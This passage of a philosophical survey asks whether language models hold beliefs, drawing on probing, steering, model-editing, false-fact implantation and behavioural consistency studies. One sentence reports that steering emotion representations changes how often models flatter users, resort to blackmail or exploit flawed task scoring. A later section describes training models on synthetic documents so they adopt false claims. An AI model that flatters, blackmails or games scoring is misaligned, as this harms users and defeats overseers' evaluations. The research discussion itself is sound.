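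Large models did well on accuracy, and steering the activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, as the use condition requires. Coherence was moderate. When Mendozza and Søgaard trained probes on varied data, they found truth directions that were consistent across topics. The results were especially encouraging for individual heads.

The finding about uniformity depends on the training data, which limits what it can show about the network. Suppose a network represents truth with two numbers in its activations, x₁ and x₂. For sentences about cities, x₁ is 1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false, while x₂ is always 0. For sentences about plants, the two numbers swap roles. A probe trained only on cities learns to read x₁ and is useless for plants. A probe trained on both subjects can learn x₁ + x₂, which gives the right answer for every sentence, even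 if the network never adds the two numbers. So a single direction can work for several subjects even though the network represents truth differently in each. A better check is to test the probe on a subject that was not in its training data. Mendozza and Søgaard did test probes across datasets as part of their measure of coherence, on which the results were only moderate.

Researchers often say that a single head has a particular job if removing it harms some behaviour, a probe can decode the relevant information from it, and restoring its activation repairs the harm. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, also tests whether the activation can carry the same computation into another prompt, and reports that an activation can meet the three usual criteria without passing this test. Transfer matters for belief because someone who believes that umbrellas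 keep people dry can use that belief when she packs for a holiday as well as when she leaves the house. A state that works only in the prompt it came from isn't available for reasoning in that way.

Mendozza and Søgaard say their results fit minimal functionalism and support the view that language models can have propositional attitudes on theories of this kind. Minimal functionalists require a belief to guide action, combine with other beliefs and respond to evidence. The steering results are good evidence that the decoded states guide action, at least if the steered behaviour goes beyond labelling sentences as true or false.

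The criteria measure the other two requirements less directly. Decoded values can be consistent without any of them having led to another. Blockhead's designers could make its answers consistent by writing them carefully, and its states still wouldn't combine in inference. Similarly, a state may be accurate about Paris because training fixed it that way, yet stay the same whatever new evidence the model reads. To show that states combine, researchers would have to change one and find that others changed as a result. They would also have to vary the evidence and find that the states changed with it to show that the states respond to evidence. So the results make it more plausible that large models have beliefs in the minimal functionalist's sense, but the criteria don't fully test what that theory requires.

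### Emotions, suppositions and graders

The criteria do exclude some other states. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies them to representations of emotion in language models. The use criterion has the strongest support, because intervening on these representations changes how often a model flatters users, resorts to blackmail, or exploits a flaw in a task's scoring to get a high score. The evidence for coherence is partial, and uniformity is not yet established. But accuracy has no counterpart, since emotions aren't true or false in the way beliefs are, and the same reasoning excludes desires.

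Suppositions are harder to exclude. The owner of the shopping agent might write, "Imagine the shop closed at four. When would a courier have to leave?" The model may then form a state with the content that the shop closes at four, combine it with the forty-minute journey, and answer "twenty past three". This state coheres with the model's other premises and affects its answer. It is inaccurate, since the shop closes at five, but researchers who test probes only on plain factual sentences will miss this, because those sentences don't ask the model to suppose anything.

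The difference between supposing and believing appears when the supposition ends. An agent that then sends a real courier by twenty past three has treated the supposition as a belief, while one that returns to the deadline of twenty past four has kept the supposition separate from its beliefs. None of the four criteria requires researchers to check what the model does after it stops supposing.

A state that tracks what graders want could meet these conditions even better. If the graders were well informed and consistent, the state would be accurate and coherent. It could also be uniform, because graders judge answers on every subject, and the model would use it because training rewards doing so. The umbrella test might not distinguish it from a belief either. If researchers changed the state so that it marked "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as something graders would reject, the model might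 recommend the newspaper to please them. To tell this state from a belief, researchers would need cases where the graders are known to be wrong, or where the model has good reason to think that nobody is grading it.

### What Noor thinks is in the jug

A model often has to keep track of other people's beliefs. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) studied how Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, does this in very short stories. In one of them, Noor, a barista, fills a jug with oat milk. A colleague then swaps it for almond milk, which Noor sees in one version of the story but not in the other. After the story, the model reads a statement about what is in the jug. The statement can be true in the story, true according to Noor, both or neither.

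| Statement | In the story | According to Noor, if she saw the swap | According to Noor, if she didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jug contains almond milk | True | True | False |
| The jug contains oat milk | False | False | True |

Zhu and colleagues trained separate probes on every attention head, some to predict the facts of the story and others to predict the main character's belief. The facts could be decoded from many heads. Most of the belief probes did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 per cent accurate. If the two versions of the story were equally common, a probe on a head that tracked only the facts couldn't be this accurate, because it would predict Noor's belief correctly when she saw the swap and incorrectly when she didn't. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applies similar probes to a model that also takes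 video, and finds many heads that track the main character's belief.

To test whether the model used this information, Zhu and colleagues steered the model and asked it questions with two possible answers. Steering was most effective along the direction a probe had learned for statements that the character believes but that are false in the story. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after steering.

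| Question about the character | Her belief is true | Her belief is false |
|---|---|---|
| What does she believe, given what she saw? | 95 → 85 | 33 → 66 |
| What will she do, given what she saw? | 92 → 88 | 30 → 41 |
| What does she believe, given what she did? | 91 → 61 | 22 → 44 |

Steering in a random direction had almost no effect. Before steering, the model usually answered questions about false beliefs with the facts. On the first kind of question, steering doubled the score for false beliefs and lowered the score for true ones by much less, so the model apparently became better at telling true beliefs from false ones. On the third kind, the average of the two scores fell slightly, from 56.5 to 52.5, which suggests that steering mainly made the model less inclined to answer with the facts. Steering towards the character's belief alone didn't help on the first kind of question, although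 probes could decode that belief. The evidence that the model uses a representation of Noor's belief is mixed.

The experiment shows why any test for belief must include accuracy, and why researchers must choose their examples carefully. A probe for what Noor believes would look like a probe for the facts in any set of stories where she sees everything that happens. Its output would differ from the facts only when she is mistaken.

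Zhu and colleagues say that the heads that track the facts reflect the model's own belief. This goes further than the experiment supports. Noor and the jug are fictional, so these heads track what is true in the story. A reader who knows that the jug in the story contains almond milk doesn't believe that such a jug exists. The state could meet all four criteria within the stories and still be closer to a supposition than to a belief about the world.

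Later work suggests that a model may store what a character believes and what is true in the same format. In *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot in Language Models*, Steele and colleagues (2026) distinguish a slot, which holds a value such as "almond milk", from a router, which selects the value that a question asks for. In three models, they copied the part of the activations that carried the answer from a question about a character's belief into a question about reality, or the reverse. The answer moved 87 to 95 per cent of the way towards the new value. The slot therefore seems to hold a value without marking whether it is what someone believes or what is true.

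If this is right, a probe that reads the slot detects a content but not an attitude toward it. "Oat milk" is Noor's belief, rather than a fact in the story, because of how the model retrieves it. This resembles Fodor's distinction between a representation and a thinker's relation to it, and it suggests that researchers looking for belief should study the router as well as the slot.

### Does behaviour have to come first?

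Friedman and Duede think that adding criteria of this kind won't solve the problem, because a mere acceptance could meet all four. They conclude that research on beliefs in networks should begin with behaviour in many settings and use probes and interventions to help explain that behaviour. They compare this with Krakauer and colleagues' argument in neuroscience that nobody can understand the brain without first studying what it enables an animal to do.

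A stronger form of the objection is that activations alone don't show that one direction stands for belief and another for supposition. Researchers chose these names because of how the states relate to sentences that people had labelled and to what the model wrote after an intervention. On this view, any claim that an inner state is a belief depends on prior agreement about which behaviour shows belief. Even the umbrella test depends on such agreement, because its result is a piece of advice, which is itself behaviour.

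Herrmann and Levinstein can accept that a belief has to guide behaviour, since their use condition requires it. The disagreement is about where to look for evidence. They chose to look inside the network partly because they thought language models offered little behaviour to study. In 2024 they could say that these models only produced text and didn't plan far ahead. That reason is weaker now that models also control agents that keep plans and act on them.

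A better reply is that researchers may need behaviour to identify a state, even if behaviour isn't enough to detect it on every occasion. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a company that uses a language model to interview job applicants. The model rejects a woman and gives lack of experience as the reason, but the transcript could look the same if it had rejected her because she is a woman. If researchers had already identified the state that carries the model's assessment of an applicant's experience, they could check whether it matched the stated reason.

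Researchers would first have to identify the state in cases where the model's behaviour left little doubt, such as when it consistently gave experienced applicants harder tasks, changed its assessment after reading a corrected CV, and kept to that assessment when more depended on the decision. They could then look for the same state in the interview. This is a reasonable way to combine the two kinds of evidence, but it works only if the state plays the same role in the interview as in the earlier cases. Uniformity therefore matters for more than making probes convenient, and researchers would need to intervene on the state during interviews too.

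## Do changes to one belief spread to others as they should?

Someone who learns that a shop closes at six, not five, usually adjusts her plans and her other beliefs about the shop without further prompting. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) argued that the mind also contains many "subdoxastic" states, which carry information and help to produce beliefs but are too isolated from general reasoning to be beliefs themselves. Much of what researchers decode from a network could be subdoxastic.

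### Grammar and early vision

People with no training in grammar can quickly learn to sort new sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. A speaker who judges a sentence grammatical believes that it is, but she can't say how she reached that verdict. Her mind presumably stores information about the rules of her language and uses it to make the judgment. Stich thought it intuitively obvious that she doesn't believe those rules.

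Early vision provides another example. Bela Julesz showed viewers a random pattern of black and white dots, with a separate copy for each eye. When he shifted a section of one copy sideways, viewers saw that section in front of the rest or behind it. Their visual systems must have registered the difference between the two copies, since nothing else in the patterns indicated depth. But the viewers could say only that some dots looked nearer than others.

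According to Stich, beliefs have two features that these states lack. People can normally become aware of what they believe and report it. Their beliefs are also inferentially integrated, which means that almost any belief can combine with others to support almost any conclusion. Suppose a linguist believes a grammatical rule, and then comes to believe that if this rule is correct, Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She will probably infer that he is. An ordinary speaker whose mind uses the same rule to process sentences won't infer this, even if she accepts the conditional.

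Gilbert Harman had argued that perception involves inference all the way from the stimulation of the retina. Because he held that the states we infer from are beliefs, he counted even retinal stimulations as beliefs. Stich agreed that something like inference may occur in early vision, but he denied that only beliefs take part in inference. He argued that if we called all these states beliefs, we would need a new word for the ones that people can report and reason with freely.

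Integration is a serious test for networks because predicting text requires a lot of information that might have no other use. Information about grammatical number, for instance, may affect only a model's choice of verb. A state that marks sentences as true could have a similarly narrow use.

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) tests integration by checking whether a model that accepts both a claim A and the conditional "if A then B" also accepts B. However, a model that had learned B separately would pass without inferring anything. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving a model a false belief, because the model is less likely to have read about that belief's consequences.

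### What an edit should change

Suppose researchers edit a model so that it says cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. At least three other answers should then change, because each follows from the baking temperature together with something the edit did not change.

| Question | Answer before the edit | Answer if the edit spreads |
|---|---|---|
| What is the right temperature for a cake in Celsius? | About 177°C | About 232°C |
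| Is an oven that reaches only 400°F hot enough for a cake? | Yes | No |
| An oven starts at 70°F and warms by 20°F a minute. How long until it is hot enough for a cake? | 14 minutes | 19 minutes |

A model that says "450°F" but still gives the old answers to all three questions has a new response to one question but little that resembles a new belief. Other answers, such as the right temperature for roasting potatoes, should stay the same. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, apply a similar idea to unedited knowledge. They assess a model's belief by whether its answers to neighbouring questions are consistent with one another, because confidence in a single answer can be misleading.

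For many questions, the edit doesn't determine the right answer. If cakes need 450°F, they might bake faster, or cooks might use a different batter. Philosophers call the general problem belief revision. Someone who accepts a claim that conflicts with her other beliefs has to give something up, and logic alone doesn't determine what. She could even reject the new claim, which would be sensible for a cook who read that cakes need 450°F.

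Researchers have often treated model editing as a kind of belief revision. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), Peter Hase and colleagues argue that this approach has a weak theoretical basis, and list twelve open problems. One is that developers want to make any edit they like, although some edits have many unknown consequences. Another is that earlier studies edited claims such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", which is too imprecise for anyone to say exactly what follows from it. Hase and colleagues also question whether language models have beliefs that can change in this way. They propose testing edits in a partly artificial setting, where researchers can calculate how an ideal reasoner would revise its probabilities.

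These problems matter less for strict entailments like the three in the table, but edits often failed to spread to those too. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues studied the "ripple effects" of edits and found that the methods of the time did not consistently change related answers.

### Implanting false facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of making a model believe something false. They used 24 false claims, from plausible ones about recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and ran most tests on Llama 3.3 70B.

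- **Prompting:** a second model wrote 20 sets of instructions designed to convince the first model of the claim, and the researchers kept the most effective.
- **Direct editing:** a method called AlphaEdit changed particular weights, so that the model linked cakes with 450°F instead of 350°F.
- **Training on synthetic documents:** the researchers trained the model on 40,000 invented textbook passages, news articles and other documents that reinforced the claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

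Each claim came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. The description settled some of the questions that the claim alone leaves open, such as whether a year would still be the same length if gravity followed a different law.

To see how far a claim spread, Slocum and colleagues gave the models tasks that depended on it indirectly. For the cake claim, they asked for code to control a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of bakeries' equipment maintenance costs, which depend on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one better, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. Prompting and document training both made models apply the false claims in these tasks, though less reliably when the claim was wildly implausible. Direct editing mostly failed, but the comparison is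 somewhat unfair because AlphaEdit, the editing method, is designed for short replacements, and the researchers had to break each description into many single-sentence edits.

In one challenge to the claim, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, whereas models trained on documents usually kept it, unless it was one of the least plausible. Longer reasoning also made little difference. A model instructed to pretend also answered direct questions well but did poorly when asked to examine its reasoning. Document training therefore seems to produce something other than a supposition.

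However, holding on to a claim is an ambiguous sign of belief. People defend their beliefs, but a belief should also respond to evidence, and the second model's arguments were often good. A model that kept the claim against every possible argument would be more dogmatic than most people.

Inside the model, ordinary truth probes usually classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false, after either prompting or document training. The probes therefore did not distinguish claims that a model would abandon under pressure from claims that it would defend. In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model. They trained probes specifically to tell the two kinds apart, and tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. These probes detected most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's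 original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a claim this way need not mean that the model disbelieves it, because the invented documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

The tests of spread are limited as evidence about Stich's criterion because the model may have learned many of the conclusions directly from the documents instead of inferring them. The descriptions already covered some of each claim's implications. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on paraphrases of the description instead of varied documents, it did about as well on direct questions but applied the claim much less in indirect tasks. They take this to mean that varied documents force the model to integrate the claim with the rest of its knowledge. But the varied documents may instead have helped because they state more of the claim's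 consequences.

A version of Stich's Chomsky example could help decide between these explanations. Researchers could tell the edited model, "Nina will sell her oven if cakes need more than 400°F," and ask whether she will sell it. No training document mentions Nina, so if the edited model answers that she will and the unedited model answers that she won't, the implanted claim has combined with a new premise. The question about warming the oven is a similar test, because researchers can choose a new starting temperature each time.

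A later study, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), tested whether a claim in the prompt could have the same effects as training on documents about it. The researchers trained a model on 200 to 500 documents for each of many facts, always with the fact in the prompt, so that the model would learn to treat whatever the prompt stated as true. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model abandoned the claim when someone argued with it over several turns, unlike models each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. So far, implanting a claim most durably seems to require training on that particular claim.

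### Consistency as a conversation grows

Most changes to what a model accepts happen during a conversation, as it reads new information. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that only some of this information should change the model's view. A model that revises too readily is as badly integrated as one that never revises, because an irrelevant remark can change its conclusions.

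*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's beliefs stay consistent after its context grows. Most such tests use questions with one right answer, so a model may change its answer just because it has found the solution. This paper uses multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, which rules out that explanation.

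Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, but models with this training also made more logical errors. A model's beliefs can apparently stay stable over a conversation even when it reasons badly from them, so stability is not enough for the kind of integration Stich described.

Models may have more trouble keeping to something they haven't stated. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a game like twenty questions, in which the model has to stick to a choice it hasn't announced. They conclude that current models often have no stable internal representation to keep their answers consistent over a long dialogue. A person who picks an animal answers every question from one belief about what she picked, whereas a model without such a state has to make each answer fit the earlier ones.

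### One representation with many uses

Evidence from inside a model bears more directly on integration. According to global workspace theory, an influential proposal in neuroscience, the brain uses a shared "workspace" to make a small part of its information available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely, on average over 1,000 texts, to produce that token now or later. Typically only about 25 of these directions are active at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

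The researchers replaced the direction for France with the direction for China while a model completed sentences about France's capital, main language and continent. The same edit produced the right answer for China each time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such replacements gave the appropriate new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. The replacements usually failed when the original word had been only weakly active.

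This is evidence that one representation can serve many purposes, but the representation is of a concept, not a whole proposition. Replacing France with China changes which country the model is dealing with, not what it believes about France. Gurnee and colleagues also accept that their method shows which concepts are active but not how the model combines them.

Some of their other experiments come closer to inference, because the model reaches an intermediate conclusion itself and changing that conclusion can change its answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must work out that the animal is a spider. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, the method succeeded 54 per cent of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with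 two larger models.

Other information has much narrower effects. In one experiment, a model read a passage with line breaks at regular intervals. When asked how long the lines were, it answered "46". After the researchers replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, it answered "65", but the edit did not change where it broke lines when it continued the passage. In another case, a model read a passage in Spanish. After the researchers replaced Spanish with French, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

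The line-length case resembles another of Stich's examples. In experiments by E. H. Hess, men usually found a woman more attractive in a photo with her pupils enlarged, but couldn't say what was different about it. Some might have noticed her pupils if Hess had asked. Stich thought that asking would lead them to form a new belief, not reveal one they already had. Similarly, a question about line length seems to make the model produce a representation that it can reason with, while the information that controls its line breaks stays isolated.

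A probe can identify the right concept while reading mostly from activations that contribute little to the model's reasoning. For questions with a hidden step, Gurnee and colleagues built probes for the intermediate concept without using their special directions. Only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in a typical probe lay in the workspace, but changing that part altered the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Changing the much larger remainder altered the answer in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when they held the workspace part fixed.

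### Fragmented minds

A change to one of a person's beliefs doesn't always spread to their other beliefs either. David Lewis explained his inconsistent beliefs about Nassau Street and the railway by saying that his beliefs were divided into fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. Robert Stalnaker held that a person can be in several separate belief states, and that reasoning often consists of combining information from them. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo hold that the information available to a person depends on what she is trying to do. For example, someone may be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt", yet agree at once that "dreamt" is one.

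Fragmentation can also keep someone from drawing an obvious conclusion. Marcus, in *Precis of Belief, Inference, and the Self-Conscious Mind*, describes a parent who finds money missing from his wallet and infers that his son is stealing again. If the thought is so painful that he instead represses it, his beliefs remain fragmented and he doesn't make the inference. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* goes further and argues that the states behind what we say and those behind our other behaviour both meet standards like Stich's imperfectly, so they are equally good candidates for belief.

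A defender of belief in networks can apply this idea to the model that Slocum and colleagues trained on a false inverse cube law of gravity. The model used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when they asked for criticism of a text that stated it. Perhaps the model has two sets of beliefs about gravity, and the kind of request determines which it uses. If Lewis could believe inconsistent things about a street, the model's inconsistency alone doesn't show that it believes neither law.

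But even if beliefs are fragmented, a state can be too isolated to count as one. Beliefs within a fragment combine, as Lewis's beliefs about the street did when he was finding his way. If the cake edit changes only the answer to the direct question, the new state doesn't combine with any others. Beliefs from different fragments can also combine. Once Lewis noticed the conflict, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest. By contrast, a speaker who reads a statement of a grammatical rule that her mind already uses may come to believe it, but the state that helps her process sentences still doesn't take part in her reasoning.

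So the pattern of a model's failures matters more than their number. Suppose the edited model gives the new answer in Celsius and rejects the 400°F oven, but wrongly gives 14 minutes as the oven's warm-up time. If it also makes mistakes in similar calculations about bread, it may just be bad at arithmetic. If it gives the new answers whenever a question mentions baking temperature, but uses 350°F when planning a birthday party, it has probably failed to retrieve the new claim, as people often fail to retrieve what they believe. Neither failure rules out belief. But if a model gives the old answers even when the question makes the connection obvious, and handles similar questions about bread correctly, it is more like the speaker with her grammatical rule.

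Researchers have to give the reminder carefully. If they first ask for the baking temperature and the model writes "450°F", it can convert that number to Celsius by reading its own answer. This would show that the model can reason from text in its context, but not that it can reason from what was edited into its weights. A better question would ask for the Celsius temperature without letting the model write the Fahrenheit figure first.

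## Can beliefs be attributed from behaviour alone?

Probes and interventions require access to a network's activations, which the developers of many leading models don't share. On two theories of belief, the lack of access may not matter much. Interpretationists hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour as rational, and dispositionalists identify a belief with a pattern of dispositions. If either theory is right, researchers could find out what a model believes by asking it enough well-chosen questions, without knowing how the network stores anything.

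### Solving for Karl

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man named Karl, but nothing about his mind, could work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. He treated this rather like solving a set of equations, in which general principles about people connect the physical facts to the unknown attitudes and meanings. According to the principle of charity, Karl mostly believes what someone with his experience ought to believe. According to another, his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.

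Suppose Karl looks in the fridge and then walks to the shop. He may want milk and believe that he has run out. His trip would make just as much sense if he hated milk and believed that the shop was the only place without any. His behaviour rules out some combinations of belief and desire, but not this one. The principle of charity rules it out, because nothing in his experience would have led him to believe that about the shop.

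Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows only which sentences a speaker accepts as true, and in what circumstances. If the speaker accepts "Es regnet" mostly when it is raining nearby, she can conclude both that the sentence means that it is raining and that he believes this. To do so, she must also assume that most of his beliefs are true, which Davidson called the principle of charity.

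Lewis's physical facts include what happens in Karl's brain, so his version of interpretationism doesn't rely on behaviour alone. Daniel Dennett's comes closer. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can take the physical stance and apply the laws of physics, or take the design stance and ask what the thing's parts are for. Or we can take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent and asking what such an agent would do, given its information and goals. The design stance is enough for an alarm clock. Hardly anyone could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits, but a good player can often predict it by assuming that the computer wants to win and has noticed the threat to its rook. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict from the intentional stance is a believer.

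Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied interpretationism to ChatGPT in a 2025 paper, *What Does ChatGPT Want?* They define it as the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. For example, if ChatGPT believes a museum is closed on Mondays and wants to help its users, it should warn a user who plans to go on a Monday, suggest another day, and leave the museum out of any Monday itinerary. If predictions like these generally come true, ChatGPT has the belief and the desire on this definition, whatever happens inside the transformer. The definition doesn't specify how good the predictions have to be, or whether the believer is the model, a single conversation or a character that the model plays.

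### Belief on the surface

Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism leads to a similar conclusion without requiring that a believer be rational. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he defends superficialism about belief. A superficialist about a property holds that whether a thing has it depends only on facts that are easy to observe. A superficialist about human beauty, for instance, thinks that only the shape and colour of a person's surface matter. Schwitzgebel counts Davidson and Dennett as superficialists about belief, and says that on their views even a lump of balsa wood would have a person's beliefs if it could somehow act and react exactly as the person does.

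His own version counts more facts as superficial. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them, to think less of a friend's taste when she buys a pair, and so on. Feelings and inferences count as superficial, along with outward behaviour, but brain structure doesn't. Someone who has only some of these dispositions, like the driver heading for the closed bridge, is an in-between case.

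Schwitzgebel supports this with an imaginary alien whose inner workings are as different from ours as possible. The alien sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoils, and afterwards behaves, feels and reasons like a person who finds them hideous. Most of us would say it believes they are hideous. If we said instead that such creatures only "schmelieve" things, we would soon want a third word for what believers and schmelievers have in common, because we usually ask what people believe in order to know how they will act, feel and reason. Schwitzgebel thinks we would use the third word as we now use "belief".

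Representationalists can answer that we also care about inner structure because it affects what a system will do in situations we haven't observed. Schwitzgebel accepts that architecture matters to us for this reason. So a superficialist can use probe results as evidence about a model's dispositions while denying that a belief consists in anything the probes detect.

Schwitzgebel proposes that machines can have belief\*, which is belief that doesn't require consciousness. A language model believes\* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, often relies on the fact when it is relevant to something else, rarely denies it or claims not to know, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and keeps to it unless new evidence comes up. He thought that the models he tried in 2025 met these conditions for common knowledge like this, but not in general. For example, when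 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt.

That model is now several generations old. Experiments are needed to tell whether newer models behave more like believers, and the answer depends partly on the measure used.

### One number behind sixteen answers

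If a person believes that a patient probably has kidney disease, this one fact about her helps to predict many others, such as whether she would order a test or bet on the diagnosis. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, published in September 2026, the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder test whether the same is true of language models. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas:

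- **Medicine:** whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given a short medical and social profile.
- **Games:** whether a certain player is secretly the werewolf in Werewolf, a game of bluffing and accusation, given a transcript.
- **Science:** which of two groups in a social science experiment scored higher on average, given what the researchers showed each group.

The 16 questions about a case all concern the same unknown. For the kidney patients, they were as follows.

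| Kind of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 3 | What is the probability that the patient has kidney disease? |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should the patient be screened? |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 10%. |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a case is nine times as costly as an unnecessary screening. |
| Bet | 4 | Win 9 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not. |

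Anyone who only wants the best average result should give the same answer in the last three examples. If p is the probability of disease, the bet gains 9p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 10 per cent. The same calculation applies to the costs.

Smolin and Wilder assume that a model has a single credence, z, in each case, and that each of its answers reflects z with some randomness. For a yes-or-no decision, they use the formula

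logit Pr(act) = a + b · logit(z)

where logit(z) is the logarithm of z/(1 − z). Each question has its own a and b, which the researchers estimate from a sample of cases. A higher a makes the model readier to act. A higher b, which must be positive, makes its choice depend more sharply on its credence. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(z) = −a/b, so this is its threshold for acting.

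Suppose a model gives a patient's probability of kidney disease as 15 per cent, calls the disease "somewhat unlikely", and puts the probability between about 13 and 30 per cent. From these three answers, the researchers might estimate z at 0.15, a logit of −1.73. If earlier cases gave a = 6.59 and b = 3 for the question with the 10 per cent threshold, the formula gives 6.59 − 5.20 = 1.39, or an 80 per cent chance that the model will recommend screening. For a patient with a z of 0.05, the chance would be about 10 per cent. The model's threshold is a logit of −6.59/3 = −2.20, or a credence of 10 per cent, so it is following the instruction.

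To test the formula, the researchers used the three likelihood answers to predict the 13 decisions in new cases, and the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. They measured success by concordance, which is how often the prediction correctly ranks two cases in which the model answered differently. Guessing would give 0.5. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Weak models scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers instead of one, or a more flexible curve, made almost no difference.

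The researchers then predicted decisions of a kind, and in an area, that they had not used to estimate the formula. The predictions remained accurate for the strongest models. This matters to interpretationists because a belief should help to predict what someone will do in a new kind of situation. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

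GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model that Smolin and Wilder show in detail, had thresholds close to the ones in its instructions. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to act when the decision was a bet. The researchers could use only the cases in which a model answered all 16 questions in the required format. Llama 3.1 70B failed to do so in more than a third of the Werewolf cases, so the results may make it look more consistent than it is.

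### Betting against one's own predictions

Other studies have found that models act against the confidence they express. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models how likely future events were. They then told the models the odds on a prediction market and asked them to bet in line with their beliefs. If a model gives an event an 80 per cent chance and the market price implies 60 per cent, it should bet that the event will happen. The models bet on the side favoured by their stated confidence at most 79 per cent of the time, and some did so less than half the time. Most could solve the same kind of problem for a coin toss, so they seem to have understood the task.

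The market odds complicate this result, because a model might reasonably treat them as evidence. If it lowered its estimate from 80 per cent but stayed above the market's 60, betting on the event would still be right. But if it adopted the market's estimate, both sides would be equally good bets, and its original confidence could not be inferred from its choice.

Pal and colleagues found similar mismatches without a market. They gave models a search tool and told them to use it only when unsure. Models generally searched more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate, and almost absent for some models. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) studied penalties for wrong answers. Models' confidence was often a useful guide to which answers were uncertain, but the models kept answering even when the penalty was high enough to make abstaining the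 better choice.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions on four medical tasks. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations so that neither answer could influence the other. A model might give two patients the same 30 per cent risk of heart disease but diagnose it only in the first. If patients like the first turn out to be ill more often, the model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. This happened to some extent for every model on every task. But adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by only about 5 or 6 per cent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout.

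Other studies test whether a model's credences are consistent with one another. If a patient's risk is 25 per cent if she smokes and 30 per cent if she doesn't, her overall risk must lie between these figures, so a model that puts it at 20 per cent is incoherent. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, concluded that the models of the time couldn't provide coherent probabilistic beliefs. Chacha Chen and colleagues also reported inconsistencies in 2026. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the rule illustrated by the patient example, and found that the most and least coherent differed by a factor of about 4.5. Persistent incoherence was also a sign that a model's estimate was wrong.

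Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, present a set of tests called CoherenceBench. One test compares a question such as "Who is the mayor of the city where this author was born?" with the easier question of who the mayor is once the model knows the city. A model shouldn't be less confident about the easier question, but a Qwen model was in 31 per cent of cases. The researchers measured its confidence by asking each question 16 times and counting how often the answers agreed. They point out that such violations could mean either that the model's credences are incoherent or that the variation in its answers doesn't reflect its credences. With only 16 answers to each question, some violations may also be due to chance.

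When Matta and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence instead, it broke the rule much less often, but only because the confidence it stated was close to 1 for almost everything. The probabilities it gave for conflicting answers to the same question were so high that they added up to far more than 1.

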